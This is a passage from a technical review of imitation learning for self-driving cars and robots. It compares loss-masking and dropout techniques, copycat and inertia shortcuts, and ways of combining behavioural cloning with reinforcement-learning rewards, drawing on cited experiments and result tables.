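and keeps only the positive gradients with probability P, or only the negative ones otherwise. For gradients of +3 and −1, P is 0.75. The update is +3 three times in four and −1 otherwise, which averages +2, the same as the plain sum. If all the gradients agree, GradDrop drops nothing, whereas imitation dropout removes the imitation loss whether or not it conflicts with the penalties.

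On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos with 40 yes-or-no attributes to predict, GradDrop lowered the error from 8.71% to 8.52%. A version that chose the sign at random reached 8.60%, so more than half of the gain did not require information about which sign was better supported. For detecting vehicles in Waymo's laser data, random choice did worse than the plain sum. It scored 50.5 on a measure that penalises boxes facing the wrong way, compared with 53 for the plain sum and 56 for GradDrop.

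### The case for fixed weights

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods beat adding up the losses. They gave the plain sum standard protection against overfitting and tuned that protection for each method. The table shows average test accuracy with 95% confidence intervals, from ten runs on overlapping handwritten digits (Multi-MNIST) and three on CelebA.

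| Method | Multi-MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 94.8% ± 0.4 | 90.90% ± 0.08 |
| GradDrop | 93.5% ± 1.3 | 90.98% ± 0.03 |
| Random weights (Dirichlet) | 94.3% ± 0.3 | 90.99% ± 0.08 |
| Random weights (normal) | 94.0% ± 0.9 | 90.95% ± 0.10 |

No method consistently beat the sum of the task losses, including on street scenes and in reinforcement learning with a simulated robot arm on 10 and 50 tasks. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods mostly reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do. On CelebA, a version of GradDrop that ignored gradient signs and masked at a tuned rate closely matched the original.

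They also analysed a rule that turns each whole loss on or off at random, which is very close to imitation dropout. They proved that its updates are certain to be zero only where every loss has a zero gradient. This result is little help when a demonstration is faulty, because there is then usually no point where the gradients of the imitation loss and the penalties are all zero.

Kurin and colleagues kept all the weights at one. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about weighted sums in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* In their large language and vision experiments, special methods gave no gain beyond what traditional optimisation could achieve. This makes ChauffeurNet's single fixed weight of 0.5 a weak baseline.

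More recent work again supports some specialised optimisers, but not random masking. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) trained networks to classify one handwritten digit and reconstruct another. Compared with separate networks for each task, training on the plain sum of the two losses was 9.0% worse, random weighting about 10% worse and GradDrop 11.6% worse. The best method, which adjusts the weights according to the gradients, was only 2.1% worse, and fixed weights copied from the end of such a run were 3.3% worse. In this test, changing the balance between the losses mattered much more than adding noise around an equal balance.

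Gama and Grassi left the random methods out of their harder tests, where adaptive methods had a clearer advantage over the plain sum. Copied fixed weights again came close to the best adaptive method, but at one learning rate their results varied widely between runs. *AutoScale* (2025) also describes fixed weights as competitive and treats the effort needed to find good ones as the main open problem.

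Peché, Tsishurou and colleagues (2026) still include random weighting as a baseline in *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning*. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026) argue in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* that random weights push the shared part of a network towards features that serve all the losses, and that this effect is stronger when the weights vary more. But they draw the weights once per batch and give them to the network as an input. ChauffeurNet masks each example separately, so the overall balance in a large batch is nearly constant, and its network has no input that indicates whether the imitation loss is on.

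### What the ChauffeurNet results can settle

Bansal and colleagues do not report the optimiser, the batch size or any clipping. Without these details and repeated training runs, readers cannot tell from the paper whether clipping, Adam, helpful noise or chance produced the gap between M3 and M4.

M4 did better than M3 with parked cars and worse with slow ones. This is weak evidence of a shift in the balance between imitation and the penalties, because M4 should have driven at least as well as M3 everywhere if noise had simply led to a better minimum. Either clipping or chance could have caused such a shift.

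Overfitting seems a less likely explanation here than in the multi-task experiments, because ChauffeurNet's training set was far larger than NYUv2's 795 images. But a policy can still overfit to common situations in a large dataset, and the paper does not compare M3's and M4's errors on new recordings.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment would keep the data, network and losses fixed and train about ten networks per setting from different random starting points. It would compare masking with a range of fixed weights, including 0.1, 0.2 and 0.33 as well as 0.5. Each comparison would run with plain gradient descent, with clipping added, and with Adam. The explanations predict different outcomes:

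| Explanation | Plain gradient descent, no clipping | One mask for the whole batch | Best fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Gap disappears | Gap grows if clipping is on | A lower weight closes most of the gap |
| Adam's rescaling | Gap disappears | Gap grows under Adam | May close the gap once the learning rate is retuned |
| Helpful noise | Gap remains | Gap probably grows | Gap remains |
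| Chance | No consistent gap | No consistent gap | No consistent gap |

Another setting could replace the coin flip with a random weight from an exponential distribution with mean 0.5. This weight has the same average and variance as the mask but almost never switches imitation off completely. If it worked as well as masking, completely removing the imitation loss would not be essential.

The driving tests would need many more than four streets, and should include slow cars as well as parked ones, so that a greater tendency to pass is not mistaken for a general improvement. Before starting these runs, engineers could measure the two gradients of one partly trained network on a few hundred batches. That would show how much noise masking adds at their batch size and how often clipping would act on it. If both were negligible, even for batches with parked vehicles, chance would become the leading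 explanation.

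## Hiding past motion from the policy to prevent shortcuts

ChauffeurNet's past motion dropout hides part of the policy's input but leaves the imitation loss on. Unlike imitation dropout, it addresses the problem that a policy can closely match recorded drivers by continuing the car's recent motion, with little regard for the road. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* that researchers had been reporting a symptom of this problem for over 15 years: policies that saw past observations often matched the recordings better than policies that saw only the present, but drove worse.

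### How the copycat shortcut arises

Successive driving actions are usually almost the same. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured this in CARLA100, a dataset of 100 hours of simulated expert driving with steering and acceleration each on a scale from −1 to 1. The squared difference between one action and the next was below 0.001 in 68.8% of cases and 0.1 or more in only 9.0%. A policy can therefore achieve a low imitation loss by repeating the previous action. Even if that action isn't an input, the policy can infer it from two successive camera frames or from the car's speed.

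Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* and illustrated it with a car at a traffic light. Suppose that in a 200-step recording, the car waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. Braking is coded as 0 and accelerating as 1. The table shows the six steps around the change for a copycat and for a policy that reads the light but is always off by 0.1.

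| | Red | Red | Red | Green | Green | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copycat, tested on the recording | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Light-reading policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copycat, driving the car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the 200 steps, the copycat makes one error of size 1, so its mean squared error is 1/200, or 0.005. The light-reading policy's error is twice as high, at 0.01. The copycat also has the lower error on held-out recordings, so the usual checks for overfitting do not reveal the problem. On the recording, the copycat is right again one step after the change, because by then the human driver has pressed the accelerator. When the copycat drives, the previous action is its own braking, so it keeps braking and the car never moves.

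In their 2021 paper, Wen and colleagues give a rough condition for this. Let ε be the share of steps at which the action changes unpredictably, counting each as an error of 1, and let M be the imitation error of the policy that drives best. Cloning favours the copycat when M is greater than ε. This is more likely when driving is smooth, which lowers ε, or when scenes are hard to read, which raises M. More recordings of the same kind of driving don't change ε.

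A policy can learn the same shortcut without seeing any past frames. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy on single camera images and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a car at zero speed nearly always stays at zero speed, and the trained policy often failed to restart after stopping. The team called this the *inertia problem*. They counted the failed episodes in which the car had stood still for at least 8 seconds before time ran out, and the share of such episodes grew as the training data increased from 2 hours to 100.

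As a partial remedy, the team also trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed, so that it would pick up visual cues such as free space ahead. In dense traffic in the training town, this raised the share of completed episodes from 28% to 42%, though some cars still failed to restart.

The shortcut also appears in simulated robots. Wen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to predict a robot's next action from its previous nine. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was one-eighth as large on a cloned policy's motion as on the expert's, so the clone was much more repetitive than the expert. A cloned two-legged walker fell over because it kept its right knee extended, and some clones controlling a third robot never started to move.

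### Masking an input and masking a loss

Masking past motion removes a cue, whereas masking the imitation loss removes a target. A copycat shortcut can survive the loss of some targets.

The traffic light example shows why lowering the imitation weight does not necessarily help. While the car waits on an empty stretch of road, penalties for collisions and for leaving the road are close to zero for both policies, so the total loss is the imitation loss times its weight. At a weight of 0.5, the copycat's loss is 0.0025 and the light-reading policy's is 0.005. At 0.1, the losses are 0.0005 and 0.001. The copycat has half the loss at every positive weight, and at zero the losses are equal because a stationary car incurs no penalty. Imitation dropout does not change the ranking either, since it leaves the imitation loss at full strength on half of the examples.

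A lower weight on the imitation loss can help where another term penalises the result of repeating an action. A collision loss does this when a policy that repeats its past actions plans a path into a parked car, and a progress reward does it when the car fails to restart. The progress reward works only if the policy gets stuck during training, which cannot happen while it only predicts actions on recordings.

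### Past motion dropout

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a stop sign. ChauffeurNet receives the car's past positions as a trail of points, which in training comes from an expert's driving. The network might learn to stop only when the trail already shows the car slowing down. In closed loop, the trail comes from the policy's own driving, which has not slowed, so the car would never stop.

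The team therefore erased the trail from 50% of the training examples, leaving only the current position. The recorded trajectory in those examples still ends at the stop sign, so the network has to predict the stop from something else in the scene.

The trail also indicates the car's speed, which is a reason to hide it only some of the time. In one example without the trail, ChauffeurNet's prediction for the first point, 0.2 seconds ahead, was spread out along the lane because the car could have been travelling at a range of speeds. But the trail is visible in half of the training examples, and extrapolating it there still lowers the loss. Dropout therefore trains the network to drive without the trail, but the network may still rely on it when it is available.

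Every ChauffeurNet model was trained with past motion dropout, so the paper does not show how much the dropout helped. Later tests of similar methods were discouraging. In the 2020 robot experiments, Wen and colleagues found that randomly hiding past observations led to less reward than ordinary behavior cloning with history on five of six tasks. In two driving studies, hiding past observations made little difference in dense traffic.

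These tests hid more than ChauffeurNet did. The robots' past observations were their only source of information about speed, and the driving policies' past camera frames also showed how other vehicles were moving. ChauffeurNet draws the car's own trail in a separate image, so erasing it leaves the last second of other traffic's motion visible.

### State dropout

*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* tested how much information a planner should receive about its own car. The tests used nuPlan, which scores open-loop accuracy and closed-loop driving from 0 to 100. In closed-loop tests, the surrounding traffic either replays its recorded motion or reacts to the car.

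| Information about the car itself | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trajectory | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Current position and heading | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| The same plus speed, acceleration and steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |

Removing the history raised the closed-loop score with replayed traffic by 25 points and lowered the open-loop score by 9 points. The planner could do without the history because it still received up to two seconds of tracked motion for the surrounding traffic.

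Adding the car's current speed, acceleration and steering angle brought back a milder form of the problem. Changing the steering angle in the input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians during a left turn made the planner produce a path off the road.

The proposed remedy, *state dropout*, keeps these values but hides them at random. The network turns each value into its own vector and combines the vectors with learned weights. During training it deletes each vector with a set probability, except those for position and heading. The study compared three rates:

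| Score | No dropout | Rate 0.25 | Rate 0.50 | Rate 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 88.33 | 89.11 | 89.12 | 87.07 |
| Closed loop, replayed traffic | 77.28 | 81.70 | 83.71 | 86.48 |
| Closed loop, reactive traffic | 74.10 | 78.44 | 77.52 | 80.59 |

The highest dropout rate gave the best closed-loop scores, so an even higher one might do better. But the scores listed for no dropout probably exaggerate the gain, because elsewhere the paper reports the same three scores for a planner that had state dropout but was not trained on randomly shifted starting positions. In the paper's direct comparison, the planner without state dropout scores 83.19 with replayed traffic and 74.79 with reactive traffic. Compared with those scores, the gain at a rate of 0.75 is 3.3 points with replayed traffic and 5.8 with reactive traffic.

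A simpler alternative to state dropout is to leave the values out entirely. Compared with the planner that saw only position and heading, the planner with state dropout scored at most about one point higher in closed loop and six points higher in open loop. On a set of harder scenarios, it scored four points higher with replayed traffic and slightly lower with reactive traffic.

The shortcut also seems to limit how much a planner improves by practising recoveries. Training from shifted starting positions, a method similar to ChauffeurNet's altered trajectories, raised the position-and-heading planner's score by up to 14 points. A similar treatment did not help the planner that received a past trajectory. The team suggests that extrapolation was that planner's main problem. If so, engineers who add recovery examples also need to address the shortcut.

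When one cue is hidden, a policy can also switch to another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone flight, the policy copied the last velocity command. Without access to that command, it relied instead on the measured velocity, which provides much the same information.

### Keeping the history without the shortcut

A policy that drives from camera images needs some past frames, because a single frame does not show how fast the vehicle ahead is moving. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Tsinghua University and several American universities developed three ways to keep this history while discouraging the policy from copying past actions.

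The first, from the 2020 paper by Wen and colleagues, uses a second network as an adversary. An encoder compresses the observations into features, and a decoder predicts the next action from them. The adversary learns to recover the previous action from the same features, and training penalises the encoder when the adversary succeeds.

Erasing all information about the previous action would also erase most of the information about the next one, because the two actions are nearly equal. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action. The encoder is then penalized only for keeping information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide, so training doesn't push it to remove what the two actions share.

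A further penalty limits the total amount of information in the features. With both the adversary and this penalty, Hopper's average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 (the expert's was 1,780), and the two-legged walker's rose from 592 to 1,296 (the expert's was 2,428). In Hopper, the adversary alone made the policy's error in predicting the expert about ten times larger, yet the robot moved better. In these tests, the policy received joint positions as numbers; the team found no significant improvement with camera images.

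*Keyframe weighting*, from the 2021 paper, changes the imitation loss itself. Wen and colleagues first train a small network ψ that sees only past actions. Its error at each step,

APE_t = (ψ(a_{t−1}, a_{t−2}, …) − a_t)²,

is large where the expert did something that past actions do not predict. The main policy then trains with higher imitation weights on those steps. In the traffic-light example, giving the one changing step a weight of 5 raises the copycat's average error from 0.005 to 5/204, or about 0.025. The light-reading policy stays at 0.01 and now has the lower loss.

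When the team set the keyframe weights too high, the policy neglected ordinary steps and sometimes failed even to follow its lane. The team also warns that wrongly recorded actions would receive high weights, since they too are unpredictable. A demonstrator's sudden swerve or late braking should also receive a high weight, so keyframe weighting could make the policy more likely to copy such faults. Boosting, a standard technique that raises the weight on any step with a high imitation error, did far worse than ordinary cloning.

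*Residual action prediction* splits the network into two modules. Chuang and colleagues give the observation history to the first, a memory module, and train it to predict the change in action, a_t − a_{t−1}. Knowing that the car was braking does not by itself predict whether it is about to stop braking, so storing the previous action would help little with this task. The second module combines the memory with the current image to choose the action. The team blocks the second module's training signal from reaching the memory module, because that signal could reintroduce the shortcut.

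The 2021 and 2022 papers tested their methods in dense CARLA traffic, with the car's speed withheld. The table gives the percentage of episodes that the policy completed without a crash, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Wen and colleagues (2021) | Chuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Frame history | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| History hidden at random | 25.3 | 35.6 |
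| Adversary | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Keyframe weighting | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Residual action prediction | – | 52.0 |

The two teams' results for ordinary cloning with history differ by more than eight points, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The gains from keyframe weighting and residual prediction are larger. But when the policy also received the car's speed, keyframe weighting worked only about as well as discarding the history. The policy trained with keyframe weighting completed 43.4% of episodes, against 42.7% for a policy that saw only the current frame and 33.0% for ordinary cloning with history.

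Chuang and colleagues also tested directly for copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy kept driving, then replaced the past frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The ordinary policy switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases, the keyframe policy in 23.0% and the residual policy in 16.2%. Some of these stops may have been reasonable, because repeating a frame also makes the traffic ahead look stationary.

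Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* that a policy can avoid getting stuck by accelerating more, but then hit more cars, a trade-off that success rates can hide. Their method compresses a bird's-eye view of the scene into 128 numbers and keeps only the two whose past values help to predict the car's speed. Compared with earlier imitation planners, it reduced inertia failures, in which the car gets stuck, by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%.

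### The same history with different goals

Ordinary driving data is a weak test of whether a planner copies past motion, because the car's past motion usually predicts where it goes next. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a benchmark called Causality9k in which the same one-second history can lead to several goals. They took 3,888 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and searched the map for other places the car could have reached by going straight, turning or changing lanes, which produced about 9,100 test cases.

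The imitation planner, MTR, predicts six possible trajectories. When it followed the most probable one, it reached the recorded goal in 51.0% of cases in the original scenes but only 20.6% on Causality9k. Following whichever trajectory came nearest to the goal raised the Causality9k rate to 30.8%.

The alternative, MTR-SAC, adds reinforcement learning. It uses Soft Actor-Critic to train a new policy on the internal features of the trained MTR network and the car's position, speed and goal. The policy earns reward for progress, smoothness and arrival, and is penalised for collisions and leaving the road. This stage doesn't use demonstrations as targets, so imitation affects the new policy only through the features. The table shows the results on Causality9k, in percent.

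| Training | Reaches the goal | Collides | Leaves the road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.1 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
| MTR-SAC | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

MTR-SAC reached more goals, but it collided or left the road in 49% of cases, twice the share for imitation alone. The paper describes the combination as safer, which these figures contradict. Making the penalties for collisions and leaving the road five times heavier reduced road departures from 26.8% to 23.9% of cases but increased collisions from 23.0% to 27.3%.

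Zhou and colleagues label the last column "stuck", but it includes any car that had no accident and did not get within two metres of the goal, even one that drove smoothly to a different exit. MTR-SAC also receives the goal as an input and earns a large reward for reaching it, whereas MTR never learned to drive towards a goal. Some of the improvement therefore comes from knowing where to go. Training an imitation policy with the goal as an input would show how much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning.

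### When more data does not remove the shortcut

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that a shortcut exactly solves the imitation problem in one setup. In this setup, a large pretrained robot policy stays frozen and proposes an action a_b. When it goes wrong, a human operator takes over and performs a_h instead. A small network learns the correction, a_h − a_b, which the robot later adds to the large policy's proposed actions.

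The trouble starts if the small network receives a_b as an input. It can then output f − a_b, where f is any function of its inputs, and the robot's action becomes

a_b + (f − a_b) = f.

The large policy's proposal cancels out, so the training error is the distance between f and the operator's action. For any training set, learning the correction is therefore the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch.

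Guo and colleagues also address this by hiding an input. Their small network, which corrects the large policy's proposed action, receives the camera images, the robot's position, and the size of the proposed step, but not the rest of the proposed action. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large policy alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding the correction raised this to 95.0%, but success fell to 40.0% when the small network also received the full proposed action.

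The shortcut is harmful because a small network has to learn the whole task from a few corrections. The theorem does not show that the shortcut is harmful in itself, since a clone of the operator could be a good policy with enough takeovers and a large enough network.

Guo and colleagues also distinguish their case from the copycat problem, in which the previous action only happens to predict the next one. At the traffic light, a policy that read the signal perfectly would have zero error and would outperform one that repeated its previous action. More varied recordings or a better network could therefore remove the shortcut in principle, but in experiments by Codevilla and colleagues, more hours of similar driving made the inertia problem worse.

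## Mixing imitation with reward at a fixed weight

Hiding part of a policy's input does not correct faults in the demonstrations. Suppose the recorded driver does 70 km/h on a road where the reward is highest at 60. Engineers can train on both signals at once and keep the imitation weight λ constant. With quadratic penalties, as in the earlier example of the gap to a parked vehicle, training looks for the speed v that minimises

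λ(v − 70)² + (v − 60)²

and the minimum lies at

v = (70λ + 60) / (λ + 1)

With λ = 1 the policy drives at 65 km/h, and with λ = 0.1 it drives at about 60.9 km/h. It exceeds 60 km/h by 10λ/(λ + 1), which shrinks as λ decreases but is zero only when λ = 0.

The result depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose the reward instead falls by one point for every km/h above 60. At λ = 1 the policy then drives at 69.5 km/h, but at λ = 0.05 or less it drives at exactly 60. Even weak imitation can raise the speed slightly under a quadratic penalty, because that penalty flattens out near 60, whereas a linear penalty is equally steep at every speed above 60, so sufficiently weak imitation does not raise the speed at all.

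If the reward does not depend on speed, λ(v − 70)² is the only term that does, so the best speed is 70 at every λ above zero. Cutting λ from 1 to 0.001 therefore does not reduce the speeding. At λ = 0, nothing in the objective sets the speed, and driving can collapse. This case is common because many driving rewards depend only on collisions and road departures.

### Why a heavier penalty may not be enough

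In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) prove a general version of the quadratic result. Their weight multiplies the safety penalty instead of the imitation loss, so a larger weight means weaker imitation. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the policy's action and the nearest safe action. At the safe policy closest to the demonstrations, the penalty has zero slope, but the imitation loss still decreases towards the unsafe demonstrations. At any finite weight, training therefore settles outside the safe set, where the distance from safety equals the slope of the imitation loss divided by the weight. In a simple simulated control task, 49% of episodes broke the limits at a weight of 10, 10% at a weight of 100 and 1% at 1,000.

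In a simulated racing test, by contrast, too heavy a penalty increased track-limit violations. The demonstrator, a fast controller, broke the limits in 31 of 120 episodes, and a plain clone of it broke them in 15.3%. The best penalty weight, 0.1, lowered this to 5.8%, but a weight of 10 gave 20.7%, worse than with no penalty. The formula describes where training would eventually settle, but a heavy penalty can slow or destabilise training before it gets there.

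Cao and Borrelli did better by keeping the two objectives separate. After each imitation step, they took up to eight steps towards the nearest safe actions, recalculating those actions each time. Violations fell to 1.0% with no increase in lap time. The gain came largely through the training data, which they collected with DAgger from states the policy reached. The safer policy reached different states and so produced different data. Even a new policy trained only by imitation on the data from such a run broke the limits in only 3.6% of episodes.

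### BC-SAC: cloning with a safety reward

Waymo tested a fixed mixture on a large scale in 2022. Lu and colleagues called their method BC-SAC because it adds behavioural cloning to Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also gives the policy credit for keeping its actions varied. The policy maximises

E_π[ Q(s, a) + H(π(· | s)) ] + λ · E_D[ log π(a | s) ]

where the entropy H measures that variety. The critic Q learns from the reward alone.

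The reward adds a term for staying on the road to the collision reward described earlier. This term starts to fall a metre inside the road's edge, reaches −1 at the edge and reaches its minimum of −2 a metre beyond it. Close passes lower the reward even if the human driver also made them, but speeding does not. The reward also leaves out red lights, lane discipline and progress, for which the team relied on imitation. A simpler reward of −1 for any collision or for leaving the road, and zero otherwise, led to more failures.

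In practice, the team applied the two objectives in separate updates, with one imitation update for every eight reinforcement learning updates and half the learning rate for imitation. With plain gradient descent, those two choices would give the imitation gradient about one-sixteenth the weight of the reinforcement learning gradient.

The demonstrations were ten-second segments from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. In simulation, other road users replayed their recorded motion. To find hard cases, the team trained a classifier to predict which segments would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them. The table shows results after training on the hardest 10% of segments, averaged over three training runs. A failure is a collision or road departure at any point in a segment. Progress is the distance covered along the route, as a percentage of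 the human driver's.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, full test set | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only (SAC) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

In adversarial imitation, the policy drives in simulation while a second network learns to distinguish its driving from the recordings. The policy is trained to make its driving harder to distinguish, with no reward for safety. On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation and 55% less often than cloning.

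On the full test set, adversarial imitation had a lower failure rate than cloning with a reward. The difference in the table is small compared with the variation between training runs, but it grew when both methods trained on all the data, to 2.48% for adversarial imitation against 3.35% for cloning with a reward. In ordinary traffic, then, adversarial imitation, which lets the policy practise in simulation, was at least as safe.

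BC-SAC also covered less distance than either imitation method, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly or stopping more. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress increased progress considerably with little harm to safety, while a large one made the policy worse. With the reward alone, the car swerved and accelerated abruptly. Adding the cloning term brought the distribution of steering and acceleration close to that of the human drivers.

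The team also sorted a sample of failures by type:

| Type of failure | BC-SAC | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Clips an object with its side | 8 | 16 |
| Drives into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Leaves the road | 2 | 8 |
| Runs a red light and collides | 1 | 2 |
| Enters another lane and collides | 7 | 0 |
| Another vehicle, replaying its recording, hits the car | 15 | 6 |

Each column adds up to 40, so the table shows the mix of failures but not how often they happened. Fewer of BC-SAC's failures were kinds that its reward penalises directly, such as clipping objects and leaving the road. In more of them, it was hit by a replayed vehicle that could not react to it, so the failure rates probably understate its advantage.

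The seven lane collisions show a limit of the speed example. The reward ignores lanes, so by the logic of that example, even weak imitation should have kept the car in its lane. But speed in the example can change without affecting anything else, whereas a car moving away from another vehicle may have to cross a lane line, and few recordings show what to do after that.

Lu and colleagues then varied the imitation weight on a tenth of the training data. They report that a balance between imitation and reward produced the fewest failures, but list having to choose that balance by trial and error as a limitation. The test measured only collisions and road departures, so it does not show at what weight, if any, the policy stops copying a human driver's speeding.

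### Imitating from the states the policy reaches

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) trained simulated highway traffic at the self-driving company Waabi. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, they report results for a baseline modelled on BC-SAC. Adding a reward to cloning reduced collisions and road departures, but the vehicles still did not drive like people. They attribute this to the fact that cloning compares actions only in recorded states.

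Their alternative starts the policy from a recorded scene, lets it drive, and penalises the distance between its position and the recorded one at each step, so the imitation loss still applies after the car has drifted. The objective also includes a reward of −1 for each collision or road departure. The team also trained the policy on staged dangers, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting in. No human had driven these scenes, so only the reward applied.

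| Weight on the reward | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, staged dangers | Distance from recorded position after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, without staged dangers in training | 0.89% | 12.13% | 4.50 m |
| 1 | 0.38% | 3.61% | 5.50 m |
| 5 | 0.38% | 3.61% | 5.16 m |
| 10 | 0.52% | 3.82% | 5.10 m |

Changing the weight tenfold made little difference, so the balance between imitation and reward may be easier to choose when imitation is applied in states the policy itself reaches. However, the table does not isolate the benefit of the reward, because the version without the reward also lacked the staged dangers.

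Zhang and colleagues also replaced the demonstrations with a reference-policy penalty. Collision rates stayed similar in ordinary scenes, but after five seconds the vehicles were 15 to 26 metres from the recorded positions, instead of about 5 metres. This fits the problem Rudner and colleagues identified with frozen policies in states far from the demonstrations.

### When the demonstrator sees more than the policy

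A fixed mixture can also help with the imitation gap. *IGDrivSim* gives the example of a car in fog that learns from recordings of driving in clear weather. The car should slow down, but none of the recordings show a driver slowing down for fog.

In a small maze experiment, the expert always knew where the goal was and took the shortest path. A clone that could see only nearby squares never learned to search for the goal, because the demonstrations contained no searching. When the expert and the clone had the same view, whether full or limited, cloning quickly reached the maximum score.

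The driving tests use Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, and restrict or distort what the policy observes. The policy loses one point for each time step in which its vehicle overlaps another and one for each time step off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenarios with at least one such event, averaged over three training runs.

| What the policy observes | Collisions: cloning | Collisions: cloning and reward | Off road: cloning | Off road: cloning and reward |
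|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the recording | 22.24 | 21.17 | 7.78 | 6.69 |
| Its own position with random errors | 22.26 | 20.94 | 8.73 | 7.25 |
| Other vehicles, hidden 70% of the time | 23.00 | 21.70 | 7.96 | 6.85 |
| A circle of 6 metres | 23.47 | 22.73 | 5.73 | 4.49 |
| A circle of 4 metres | 24.30 | 24.25 | 7.18 | 4.28 |
| A 4-metre cone | 25.16 | 24.65 | 8.34 | 7.00 |

Adding the reward lowered every figure, but the policy still collided in more than a fifth of the scenarios. *IGDrivSim* argues that rewards help because human drivers and policies perceive different things, but its results only partly support this. Road departures fell at least as much with each restricted view as with the full view, but collisions fell less with each of the three narrow fields of view than with the full view.

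With the cone, the combined policy moved further from the recorded trajectories than the clone did. It spent 3.7% of its time steps in collision, compared with 5.7% for the clone, although almost as many of its scenarios included a collision. The policies trained with a reward tended to brake hard when a hazard came into view, whereas human drivers had anticipated the hazard and braked smoothly. Hard braking is reasonable for a car that can see only four metres, but a test of similarity to human driving would wrongly count it as an error.

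### Imitation as a regulariser in reconstructed scenes

The policies in BC-SAC and *IGDrivSim* received the positions of other road users as numbers. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a policy on camera images. They rendered these images with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as many soft, coloured blobs. They reconstructed 4,305 recordings of risky, dense traffic and kept 337 for testing.

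The policy first learned by imitation from 2,000 hours of human driving. The team then alternated between imitation updates and updates with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Here imitation serves as a regulariser, a term that keeps the driving human-like while the reward changes it. The team compared five ratios:

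| Reward updates : imitation updates | Scenes with a collision | Average deviation from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 22.9% | 0.238 |
| 2 : 1 | 13.7% | 0.274 |
| 4 : 1 | 8.9% | 0.257 |
| 8 : 1 | 12.5% | 0.323 |
| 1 : 0 | 14.3% | 0.345 |

Adding reward updates clearly reduced collisions, from about 77 scenes to 30 at the best ratio. The evidence that 4:1 is better than 8:1 is much weaker, because the difference is about 12 scenes and the team reports no repeated training runs. Too little imitation also made the ride rougher, with the car's acceleration changing more abruptly at 8:1 than at any other ratio.

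The policy in the reward-only row is still shaped by imitation, because it began as a clone and the reward penalises straying too far from the human driver's path or heading. Straying too far also ends the episode, since the reconstructed images become unreliable away from the recorded route. The reward can therefore preserve a fault in the driver's choice of path even without imitation updates. The position penalty does not tie the policy to the driver's speed, because it uses the nearest point on the path and ignores when the driver was there.

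Without the reward's penalty for hitting moving road users, the policy collided in 23.8% of scenes, about as often as with imitation alone. The other penalties, for static obstacles and for departing from the human path, did not make up for its absence.

The successor, *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses imitation to train a network that proposes trajectories and reinforcement learning to train another that chooses among them. On a different set of reconstructed scenes, it collided in 25.0% of cases and RAD in 28.1%. Its reward includes a progress target of 1.05 to 1.10 times the progress of a clipped version of the human trajectory. This reward does depend on pace, but a human driver who speeds raises the target. In the running example, the reward would no longer be highest at 60, and reducing imitation would not bring the speed down to the limit.

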